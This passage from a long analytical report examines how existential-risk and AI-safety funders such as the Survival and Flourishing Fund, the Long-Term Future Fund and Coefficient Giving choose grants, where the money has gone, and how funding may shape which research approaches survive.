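6. The software spends the budgets in turns, each time giving a small sum to whichever applicant that evaluator now values most. In 2021 the sum was $1,000.
7. The funder can adjust the result.

Suppose one evaluator has $110,000 and two applicants, A and B. The evaluator values the next dollar to A at 10 − 0.05*a* and the next dollar to B at 8 − 0.02*b*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts already given, in thousands of dollars. The first $40,000 goes to A, which lowers the value of A's next dollar to 8, the same as B's. From there the software keeps the two values equal. A's value falls two and a half times as fast as B's for each dollar given, so B gets $2.50 for every dollar A gets, and the remaining $70,000 divides into $20,000 for A and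 $50,000 for B. A ends up with $60,000 and B with $50,000, and the next dollar to either is worth 7 (10 − 0.05 × 60 = 8 − 0.02 × 50 = 7).

Suppose a second evaluator joins with $40,000. This evaluator agrees with the first about A and B, but also values a third applicant, C, at 12 − 0.1*c*. The first evaluator thinks C is worth nothing. As the two take turns, C remains the second evaluator's best option until it has received the whole $40,000. The first evaluator's money divides as before, so A gets $60,000, B $50,000 and C $40,000.

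Averaging the two opinions would have left C with nothing. The curves for A and B would stay the same, but C's first dollar would be worth only 6, halfway between 12 and 0. About $71,000 of the combined $150,000 would go to A and $79,000 to B, and the money would run out while another dollar to either was still worth more than 6. Under the S-process, C needs only one enthusiast with a budget. That person gains nothing by exaggerating C's worth to 1,000, since the budget is still $40,000.

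The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows the same pattern in a real round. Six evaluators worked on a main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. The organisers added an artificial evaluator that used the average of everybody's curves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, won recommendations worth $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the freedom track and nothing from the artificial evaluator, which accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in the round. The freedom track's money may already have met the institute's most valuable needs, so the zero doesn't prove that the typical evaluator disliked it. A clearer case is the company Ovelle Bio, which received a $667,000 recommendation that at least two evaluators publicly disowned.

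An enthusiastic evaluator can help an applicant only if the funder has put that person on the panel. An evaluator in the 2021 round, who was not an effective altruist, reported that most of the others thought largely in terms of effective altruism. Most of the round's $9.6 million went to organisations openly branded as part of that movement, though the fund had no formal connection to it. In 2026 the fund added themed rounds, with their own evaluators, partly to reach different kinds of organisation.

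Applicants can also get a larger grant by asking for more. In 2021 an evaluator drew each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent between them. In the example above, A's curve reaches zero at $200,000. If A convinced the evaluator that it could use up to $400,000, and the value of the first dollar stayed the same, its curve would become 10 − 0.025*a*. A would then get about $93,000 of the first evaluator's $110,000 instead of $60,000, and B would drop to $17,000, though neither project had improved. The 2021 evaluator therefore told future applicants to ask for a lot of money and have a credible story about how they would spend it.

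The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told its 2026 evaluators to expect 30 hours of work on about 200 proposals, or about nine minutes each. The year before, there were about 120 proposals. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the evaluators, says its author probably read no application in full and that evaluators often relied on AI summaries. The author also found that a colleague's curves gave no value to any money an applicant received beyond $1.7 million, which the colleague changed after a challenge. Another participant, who may have been that colleague, endorsed the critique but thought the curves had made more sense in context. A member of the organising team corrected several points, explaining that evaluators had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50, and could divide the deeper work among themselves. The critic still thought the system probably captured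 more than half the value that a better one could have produced with the same budget.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four of the fund's rounds, agrees in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the process is under strain, though he views it positively overall. Lightcone Commons uses the same method with several funders. When they all want to fund a project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Applicants have much less to write, and evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, whether or not it applied. Evaluators can also skip whole subjects. Mowshowitz plans to do that by default with proposals outside his main interests, which will give him more time for the rest. If every evaluator skips a subject, however, nobody will consider the proposals on it.

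### Voting by committee

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager, called the principal investigator, studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold varied between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same method, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3.

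Under this rule, a project fails if one manager gives it the maximum of +5 and the other four give it 0, because its average is only 1. A project that all five give a 3 passes. Averaging therefore favours proposals that nobody minds. It also lets one strong opponent block a grant, since four scores of 4 and one of −5 average 2.2. This can help if the opponent has noticed a danger the others missed. In the S-process, by contrast, an evaluator who fears that a project will do harm can argue and publicly object but cannot stop a colleague from funding it.

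Whether a proposal is funded depends on the threshold as much as on the scores. Votes of 3, 3 and 2 average 2.67, which is enough for a grant if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 2.9. If the threshold changes from year to year, a proposal could fail in one year with the same scores that would have passed in another.

The fund relied largely on managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head defends that choice, arguing that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work and struggle to develop the deep understanding needed to back an overlooked idea. But the fund did not keep up as it grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 between March 2022 and March 2023. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* admits that the fund could not reliably answer urgent applications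 in time.

EA Funds has instead given the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and plans to add a second full-time grantmaker. The new fund takes applications from anyone at any time and expects its grants to typically be less than $150,000. Its launch announcement doesn't include a voting rule, so it is unclear whether the fund will keep using the average score. Giving What We Can, a charity that assesses other grantmakers, plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027 (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026).

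The change also narrows what an applicant can propose. The old fund could support any longtermist work, though it had come to concentrate on AI. For now, the new fund will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI, so someone studying how to feed people after a nuclear war has one fewer place to apply for a small grant.

### Stated criteria and personal judgement

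Funders say they ask similar questions: how much good a project might do, whether the applicant can carry it out, whether it would go ahead without their support, and whether it could backfire. Many also want a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how the work would lead to the result. Applicants can't look up the answers to any of these questions in advance.

Toner said openly in 2016 that Open Philanthropy did not require a track record or strong evidence. Its staff liked projects that filled a gap in a field, and were particularly drawn to people who seemed "especially competent and/or aligned with our values". If the person was strong enough, they did not want to worry too much about whether the idea looked strong to them. Choosing grants this way can favour newcomers without credentials, because a grantmaker can back someone based on a few conversations. It also lets a funder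 openly prefer one competent person to another for sharing its values.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund opposed funding people on talent alone, arguing that poor work lowers the quality of a small field and attracts more poor work. The manager also compared the fund with academic peer review, where reviewers have more time and can read the finished work, while a grantmaker has to guess how a project will turn out. In existential-risk research, even the finished work may not show whether a grant was worthwhile, because nobody can observe how many catastrophes it prevented.

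Grantmakers therefore rely on signs of quality, and critics disagree about which signs they overuse. *An Opinionated Review* faults Open Philanthropy for leaning on credentials and lacking people who could judge conceptual research on its merits. The 2021 S-process evaluator saw a conventional wisdom about which activities "count" as having impact, which let papers on AI policy, for example, pass with little proof that they changed anything. The evaluator also thought that panels considered whether an applicant made them uncomfortable. If so, an unfamiliar proposal starts at a disadvantage even when the panel has no objection to its conclusions.

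Legal and reputational concerns also affect which grants are made. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, could comfortably handle most grants, but not all of the ones the fund's managers liked best. Grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics took much more time and created more risk. The fund's outgoing head admits to gradually changing what to consider to suit the charity's operations. This effect would not show up in the scores, because some ideas would never have come up for a vote.

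### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Grantmakers in this field often know the people they assess, and they move between funders. The former Coefficient grantmaker left for the Astralis Foundation. Lundin used to run Astralis's AI programme, and the Long-Term Future Fund's former head now advises him. A rule that barred grantmakers from assessing anyone they know would exclude many of the best-informed judges.

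In the S-process, evaluators declare their conflicts of interest at the start, and their colleagues vote on who should be recused. In 2021 a recused evaluator could answer questions about an organisation but not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to it. Because any other evaluator can still fund the organisation, recusal does little to hurt its chances, but the rule also would not stop two evaluators from each funding the other's organisation. The 2021 evaluator found the panel cooperative and found no such strategy. Outsiders cannot check this, since three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, and the people who award speculation grants can also remain anonymous.

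When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers disclosed a conflict of interest. They had decided to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, much of it through Lightcone Commons, which one of them, Habryka, had just founded. Lightcone waived its usual 5 per cent fee, worth at most $140,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader welcomed the waiver but said the choice of recipients was a larger risk, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

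Under Lightcone's normal charges, evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders entrust to them, so one who directs $10 million earns $200,000. This may attract better evaluators, but it also pays them for persuading donors.

Coefficient's description of its process includes no rule on conflicts of interest. Coefficient may well apply one internally, but applicants can't tell from the description when an investigator has to step aside.

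### What refused applicants learn

Refused applicants often get no explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no individual guidance and does not suggest other funders. After requests for feedback overwhelmed its managers, the Long-Term Future Fund offered comments only on applications where a manager actively wanted to give them. Coefficient describes in detail how successful proposals progress, but does not say what it tells other applicants.

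Grantmakers have reasons besides lack of time to be cautious about what they tell applicants. The former Coefficient grantmaker warns that a badly worded email can carry more weight than its sender intended, because the recipient may depend on the sender's goodwill. But if grantmakers stay silent, an applicant can't tell whether to improve a weak proposal, approach a different funder because this donor would never support it, or try again later because nobody had time to assess it.

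Some published material partly fills the gap. The Long-Term Future Fund once drew up a list of fictional grants, based on its ranking of six months of real applications, which gave outsiders some idea of its threshold for funding. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund may publish their own curves if they protect applicants' privacy and their colleagues' anonymity. The Transformative AI Fund has promised to explain a selection of its grants in quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026, but it has not promised to explain refusals.

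## Which people, institutes and ideas have been funded

Most of the money goes to work on AI. If Coefficient Giving's 2025 totals for AI, biosecurity and its general catastrophic-risk list don't overlap, AI received at least 68 per cent of the three combined. The true share is probably higher, since the catastrophic-risk list can include AI projects.

Coefficient sorts its grants by the fund that paid for them, and a fund can cover several subjects. Its totals therefore don't separate technical AI safety from AI governance, or show how much went to nuclear risk, philosophy or general existential-risk research.

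### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants by subject

The Survival and Flourishing Fund names every recipient, so outsiders can sort its grants by topic. They have to sort them by what the recipient does, because the stated purpose is nearly always "general support".

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, breaks down the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round by subject. It uses the websites of 89 organisations to assign each one or two subjects, based on its work in the past two years. The low estimate for a subject counts only grants to organisations that clearly specialise in it, and the high estimate adds the full grant of every organisation with some link to it. At the midpoint of these estimates, AI received $29.4 million (86 per cent), biosecurity $2.6 million and all other catastrophic risks $0.16 million. The low estimate for those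 other risks is $30,000, which the fund recommended for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

The table below breaks down the AI funding further and adds the 2026 main round. Each grant counts in full under the recipient's main activity, judged from its name, stated purpose and what is generally known about it. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

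| Recipient's main activity | 2025 | Share | 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance, policy and advocacy | 16.6 | 48% | 17.5 | 28% |
| Technical AI safety and security | 7.2 | 21% | 22.2 | 35% |
| Training, community and media, mostly about AI | 4.6 | 13% | 9.1 | 14% |
| Biosecurity | 2.3 | 7% | 1.6 | 3% |
| General existential-risk research and philosophy | 0.5 | 2% | 1.7 | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
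| Other or unclear | 3.2 | 9% | 11.1 | 18% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) counts as governance because it now works mainly on policy and public communication, though it became known for technical research. Governance would still be well ahead in 2025 if MIRI's $1.6 million were counted as technical research. The 2026 figures are less certain because the last row includes $3.0 million for Oath Technologies, whose work the list does not describe. The 2025 amounts also include $9.7 million in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere.

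Technical work overtook governance in funding in 2026, partly because Moskovitz joined the round and is paying for about $11 million of the $22 million in technical grants. Biosecurity funding fell in dollars, although the round nearly doubled. Two groups that campaign for or research longer human lifespans received $2.1 million between them, more than the fund gave to biosecurity.

Coefficient has been expanding its biosecurity work quickly, which may have made this fund's help seem less necessary. In a message in *Open Thread 428*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Coefficient says it most wants to support protective equipment and clean air, the overlap between AI and biology, policy, and training for new specialists.

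### The largest grants

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is about two and a half times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Coefficient also gave Redwood Research a two-year grant of more than $70 million. Redwood is best known for work on "AI control", finding ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is working against its operators. The grant averages more than $2.9 million a month, which exceeds the combined total of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to Redwood in 2022 ($1.3 million) and 2023 ($1.1 million). Neither of the Coefficient grants appears in Coefficient's database, so outsiders cannot look up their terms or budgets there.

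Coefficient also wants to help create new organisations, as it is doing with Tsimerman's institute. In September 2026 it launched a call for founders, Project Tailwind. Funding ranges from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that don't concern catastrophic risks from AI.

Tallinn's largest grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is the $4 million he gave in 2024 to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a programme on safe AI. The fund's Initiative Committee, which acts without applications, recommended the grant outside the competitive rounds.

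Tallinn has also supported METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. In early 2023 he gave $3.2 million to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. METR has since received recommendations for another $3.0 million. Laboratories, governments and journalists now cite its measurements.

### Institutes and authors

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose books made existential risk widely known, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy awarded the institute £13.3 million in 2018. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn and the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $495,000 to support it through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups. They gave another $270,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the institute.

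The institute closed in April 2024. By its own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money since 2020 and then declined to renew its staff's contracts. It had not lost its donors, who continued to fund people and projects that came out of it. Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, received $170,000 in 2024 and $80,000 in 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, now independent, won recommendations of $756,000 in 2025 and $826,000 in 2026. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which won a grant of $311,000 for the whole group in 2025.

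William MacAskill was a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, also in Oxford, which used philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund originally recommended $252,000 for the institute in 2024, but the fund's current list omits the grant, so the institute may never have received the money. It closed in 2025. MacAskill now works at Forethought Research, which studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI. Forethought won $103,000 in 2025 and does not appear among the 2026 grants.

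Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, shows how quickly support can change. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for it over two years, part of which came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $54,000 in 2024, $1.6 million in 2025, and nothing under MIRI's own name in 2026. Most of the 2025 money was a pledge of $1,392,000, which MIRI could collect in full only if it raised the same amount from other donors before the end of the year.

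Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track that year. The track's six evaluators together recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, so the large grant cannot have come from its leaders. Still, authors whom the field's donors have supported now help choose other grantees. Soares and Yudkowsky are among Lightcone Commons' fifteen confirmed evaluators.

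Tallinn co-founded and helped fund the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $145,000 for the centre in 2021, plus $37,000 through the Berkeley charity. In 2024 a Cambridge programme on the future of AI received $280,000. The centre has no grant under its own name in the 2025 or 2026 rounds. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was a main-track evaluator in 2025, so a lack of connections is unlikely to explain the absence.

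These sums are small beside what Coefficient now gives to technical laboratories, but a few hundred thousand dollars, which a laboratory might spend in a week, can pay a philosopher for several years. The money went to a handful of people as general support, which let them decide what to write about.

### Books, journalism and other media

General support makes it hard to trace who funded a particular book. Ord was working at the Future of Humanity Institute when he wrote *The Precipice*, so the institute's donors contributed to it at least indirectly. In 2025, MIRI received a $1.6 million grant recommendation and was promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the grant list does not link the recommendation to the book.

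A few grants mention books. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to give mathematics olympiad prizewinners copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which teaches methods of reasoning. AuthorBot received $27,000 in 2026 for "depicting aligned AI through books".

Support for journalism is larger and easier to follow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of $520,000 in 2024, $783,000 in 2025 and $807,000 in 2026 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and places reporters. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Transformer's articles about AI philanthropy are therefore paid for by the two funders most likely to feature in them. Transformer discloses this, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell from the disclosure which stories the publication never pursued.

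Tarbell had unusually broad support. All three tracks backed it in 2025, and more than half of its recommendation came from the artificial evaluator that averaged everyone's views. This is some evidence that no single faction is buying favourable coverage, though all the evaluators worked for the same donor.

Tallinn has also supported writers directly. The fund's 2024 list includes a $200,000 "unconditional gift" to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and was one of the fund's evaluators that year. HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, received $1.2 million for an AI safety project in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants include another $1 million for it.

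### The Fairness Track and AI ethics

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track supports uses of AI that empower disadvantaged people, resist monopolies and include more of the world in governing the technology, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Shapira was an evaluator in the 2026 main track. The Fairness Track is the clearest evidence against a simple version of a complaint critics often make, that existential-risk and longtermist funding favours distant catastrophes over the harms AI causes now, such as discrimination and the concentration of power.

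The track's three evaluators in 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman, had all worked on the ethics or social effects of AI. They recommended $1.8 million, about 5 per cent of the round and less than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. Their largest recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a well-established group with other supporters. Only three of the 88 grants depended entirely on them:

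- $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation
- $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University
- $141,000 for a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

Those three grants come to $506,000, or 1.5 per cent of the round. The track's total understates the interest in fairness, because evaluators could fund applications from any track. Applicants that asked to be considered only under fairness received $3.6 million, twice the total that the Fairness Track's evaluators recommended.

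The 2025 figure was also unusually low. The track's evaluators recommended about $2.5 million in 2024 and $8.0 million in 2026, around 13 per cent of the round in both years. In 2024 the fund supported Brown University's AI Governance Lab ($326,000), Emma Pierson's research at Berkeley ($365,000) and a University of Rhode Island laboratory that studies machine learning in its social setting ($163,000). It also gave $75,000 to FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. AI ethics researchers can therefore get money from this donor, but much less than AI safety researchers do.

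AI safety and AI ethics researchers seem to work largely apart. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two.

Whether the 80 per cent figure is striking depends on the relative size of the fields. If they were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one field. If one field had 90 per cent of the researchers, 82 per cent would (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

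Even a real separation between the two fields would not show that funders caused it. Their researchers often train in different departments, use different methods and disagree about which harms matter most. Many also work for companies or rely on public grants. To test the effect of funding, someone would need to know who paid for each paper and whether researchers changed collaborators after winning a grant.

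### What receives little money

ALLFED's grants help test the claim that funders have lost interest in catastrophes other than AI and pandemics. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports an impression that the Survival and Flourishing Fund used to spread its money more widely, with more for nuclear risk and for preparing for disasters of any kind, but it does not analyse the earlier rounds in the same depth.

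| Round | ALLFED | Whole round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $979,000 | $9.6 million | 10.2% |
| First half of 2023 | $1,159,000 | $21 million | 5.5% |
| 2024 | $113,000 | $19.9 million | 0.6% |
| 2025 | $30,000 | $34.3 million | 0.1% |
| 2026 | $673,000 | $63.1 million | 1.1% |

The decline to 2025 is steep compared with the totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The partial recovery in 2026 came mostly from Moskovitz, who is paying $562,000 of that year's grant. A single organisation may lose support for reasons specific to it, so these figures only suggest a general trend.

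The two main rounds funded almost no work on climate change as a catastrophic risk. One reason could be that climate work already attracts far more philanthropy than AI safety, though that doesn't show that work on the most extreme climate risks is well funded. The fund opened a separate climate round of $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but had not published the results by 1 November.

Research on how whole societies collapse also gets little funding. The Odyssean Institute, which combines the study of complex systems with citizens' deliberation, received $79,000 in 2025. Work on other political dangers may get much more. The Freedom Track's stated aims include preventing concentrations of authority, and its evaluators recommended $31.2 million in funding in 2026, the most of any track. But they could fund anything, so that total doesn't measure spending on political risk.

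Groups based outside Britain and the United States account for at least $7.7 million of the 2026 main round, or 12 per cent. They include a research group in Prague ($1.6 million), the Singapore AI Safety Hub ($970,000) and Kenya's ILINA Program ($580,000). Europe and Singapore dominate these grants. ILINA is the only clearly African recipient, with under 1 per cent of the round. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million more for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

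Moskovitz's grants also complicate two complaints about his preferences. In 2026 he gave $785,000 to the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, although Coefficient had named some conservative AI policy groups as an example of work the couple would rather not fund. He is also giving $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Coefficient turned down PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation.

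No grant in either round is plainly for criticism of longtermism, but critics have worked at funded institutes. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at the Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. Donors therefore helped fund the institutes where two of their best-known critics worked, which is different from choosing to fund the criticism.

### Why a lopsided portfolio does not prove bias

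If a fund receives 270 applications about AI and 30 about everything else, and accepts 30 per cent of each, it will make 81 AI grants and 9 others. AI then gets 90 per cent of the grants, although the fund treated both groups alike. The same list of grants could come from a fund that received 150 applications of each kind and accepted 54 per cent of the AI proposals but only 6 per cent of the rest.

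Even the second result could be fair if the AI proposals were much better. The published lists leave out refused proposals, so outsiders cannot compare the numbers or quality of the proposals. The funder also influences who applies. Tallinn's published priorities put the risk of extinction from AI first, which may discourage people who study other risks from applying.

Evaluators cannot be sure that they chose the best work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, but says that by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support or he could seriously investigate. Good proposals therefore probably went unfunded, but this does not make it likely that they were rejected because of their subject or the applicants' opinions.

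The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists funding recommendations beyond the amount Tallinn provided, so that other donors can take them up. The evaluators liked these projects, so the list gives little information about proposals that all of them dismissed.

Manifund would allow a better test, because its applicants post their proposals in public before anyone decides whether to fund them. Outside experts could grade those proposals without knowing which were funded, then check whether equally good work on unpopular subjects went unfunded more often. Manifund gives less than 1 per cent of the field's money, so even a clear result would not settle whether Coefficient is fair.

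## How funding changes what researchers study and say

A funder could judge every proposal fairly and still change which views are common in a field, because researchers need money to stay in the field and to train the next generation. This can happen in at least four ways.

| Mechanism | What happens | What outsiders would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Researchers keep their views, but only some approaches attract enough money to survive | The mix of approaches changes as people arrive and leave, while individuals' views stay the same |
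| Redirection | Researchers move to topics that have money | People change subject after a new funder arrives, and may change back if it leaves |
| Anticipation | Researchers avoid work they think will displease funders | People say things anonymously, or once they have other income, that they don't say in public |
| Deference | Funders copy one another | A first grant makes a second more likely even if the second funder has learned nothing new about the work |

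More than one of these can operate at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, protecting critics from retaliation would reduce anticipation but not selection, because selection doesn't involve anyone changing their behaviour to please a funder.

### How a funder can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use a disaster in cardiology to explain selection. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, and in 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed that suppressing the irregularity with drugs might prevent them. He also warned that the drugs could make some patients worse and that most people with the condition needed no treatment. His group tested whether the drugs kept patients alive, and those tests took years.

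Two other researchers, Morganroth and Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They tested whether a drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks and cost much less. Drug companies paid for this kind of study and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American regulator should assess the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

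Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with the companies. But researchers like him could now publish more, and they went on to write textbooks and advise the regulator. Their test became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

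Industry money might still have influenced these researchers without their noticing. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which it cannot happen. Twenty simulated researchers compare two treatments, one that works 50 per cent of the time and one that works 45 per cent of the time:

1. Each researcher tests whichever treatment they currently think is better, then updates that belief using their own results and their colleagues'.
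2. Researchers use different methods, so some overestimate a treatment and others underestimate it.
3. A company wants the worse treatment to win. It pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes that treatment look more than 3 percentage points better than it is.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs many trials.

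In the model, the company's grants leave fewer researchers using the better treatment, even though nobody lies or changes method for money. Larger grants make this worse. The effect disappears if everyone uses the same method, because the company then can't choose whom to fund by their method. The company is exploiting the variety of methods that philosophers of science usually recommend as a protection against shared mistakes.

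An independent funder does not necessarily reduce bias. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their simulations that funds anyone who runs at least 75 trials per round. If two researchers can each run 70 trials and the company pays for one of them to run 20 more, that researcher qualifies for public money as well, while the other gets nothing. This merit-based agency made the bias worse in the simulations, and it helped only if it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

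*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) simulates a company that funds scientists. Like a real company, it does not know in advance whose methods will favour its product, so it learns from the results of the scientists it funds. With 100 scientists and 400 rounds, the company could still prevent the field from agreeing on the truth, most easily when methods varied a lot. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. The simulated company could fund as many scientists as it liked, which makes it more powerful than a real one.

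### A small preference, repeated

An invented example shows how quickly selection can work. Half the researchers in a field use approach A and half use approach B. In each round, funders support 30 per cent of those using A and 20 per cent of those using B. Everyone else leaves, and the survivors refill the field in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of A to B therefore grows by a factor of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 in each round, and after *n* rounds:

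share using A = 1.5ⁿ / (1.5ⁿ + 1)

That comes to 60 per cent after one round, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. No researcher has changed approach, and a single round would show only a modest difference in success rates.

The result depends heavily on where newcomers come from. If the survivors train only half of each new generation, and the other half comes from outside, split equally between A and B, A's share levels off at about 59 per cent. Researchers trained in departments that don't depend on the same funders can therefore preserve a good deal of variety.

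In AI safety, the main funder also pays for much of the training. Coefficient's chief executive says it made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a research training programme that a group of students began as a side project. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If fellows pick up the approach of whoever trains them, as newcomers do in the model, a funder's choice of training programmes could matter more than its choice of research projects.

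The comparison with drug companies is unfair in one respect, because the companies profited from a particular answer, while most donors to existential-risk research presumably want to know the truth. But selection requires only that a funder consistently prefer one approach, and the numbers in the example are the same whether A is better or worse. Selection helps the field improve if the funder is right about A. Otherwise the field may not discover the mistake, because nobody can run a trial to see which approach prevents extinction.

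### What an early grant does to a career

Researchers who win grants early tend to win more later, which could just mean they are better researchers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) separated luck from ability by comparing Dutch scientists who narrowly won an early-career grant of €250,000 with those who narrowly missed one. Reviewers had scored the two groups almost identically, so chance largely decided who got the money.

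Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition (28 per cent against 19 per cent). But the first grant had no visible effect on how much they published or how often other scientists cited them.

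Some of the gap arose because people who narrowly missed a first grant were less likely to apply for another. Only 40 per cent of them later sought a mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of narrow winners, and 10 per cent won one, compared with 26 per cent. So about a quarter of the narrow losers who applied were successful. If they had applied as often as the winners, and a quarter of those applicants had still succeeded, about 15 per cent would have won a grant. By this rough calculation, their lower application rate explains around 5 of the 16 percentage points. The rest could reflect the prestige of the first grant, or better proposals by people who had more time to write them.

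A much larger replication, summarised in RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, covered more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries and found a smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26 per cent of early winners later won again, compared with 15 per cent of those refused. Near the funding line the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, so most of the overall difference probably came from the quality of the applicants. The remaining difference arose mainly because winners applied more often, and there was little sign that reviewers favoured them.

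The replication also casts doubt on the idea that early rejection makes researchers stronger. Some rejected applicants who reapplied had been cited more than comparable winners, but probably because rejected researchers tended to reapply only if their work had gone well in the meantime.

Many of the academics in these studies had a university post or could apply elsewhere, so a refusal probably does more damage in existential-risk research. The replication tracked people only within a single funder, so it couldn't distinguish those who were refused and then found money elsewhere from those who gave up. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good researchers don't give up. Several existential-risk funders tell most refused applicants nothing, which probably discourages them more.

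### Paying researchers to change topic

Active grantmakers often aim to redirect research. Jake Mendel, of Coefficient's technical AI safety team, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, partly by pitching research agendas to promising people. If this works, some researchers will study things they would not otherwise have chosen.

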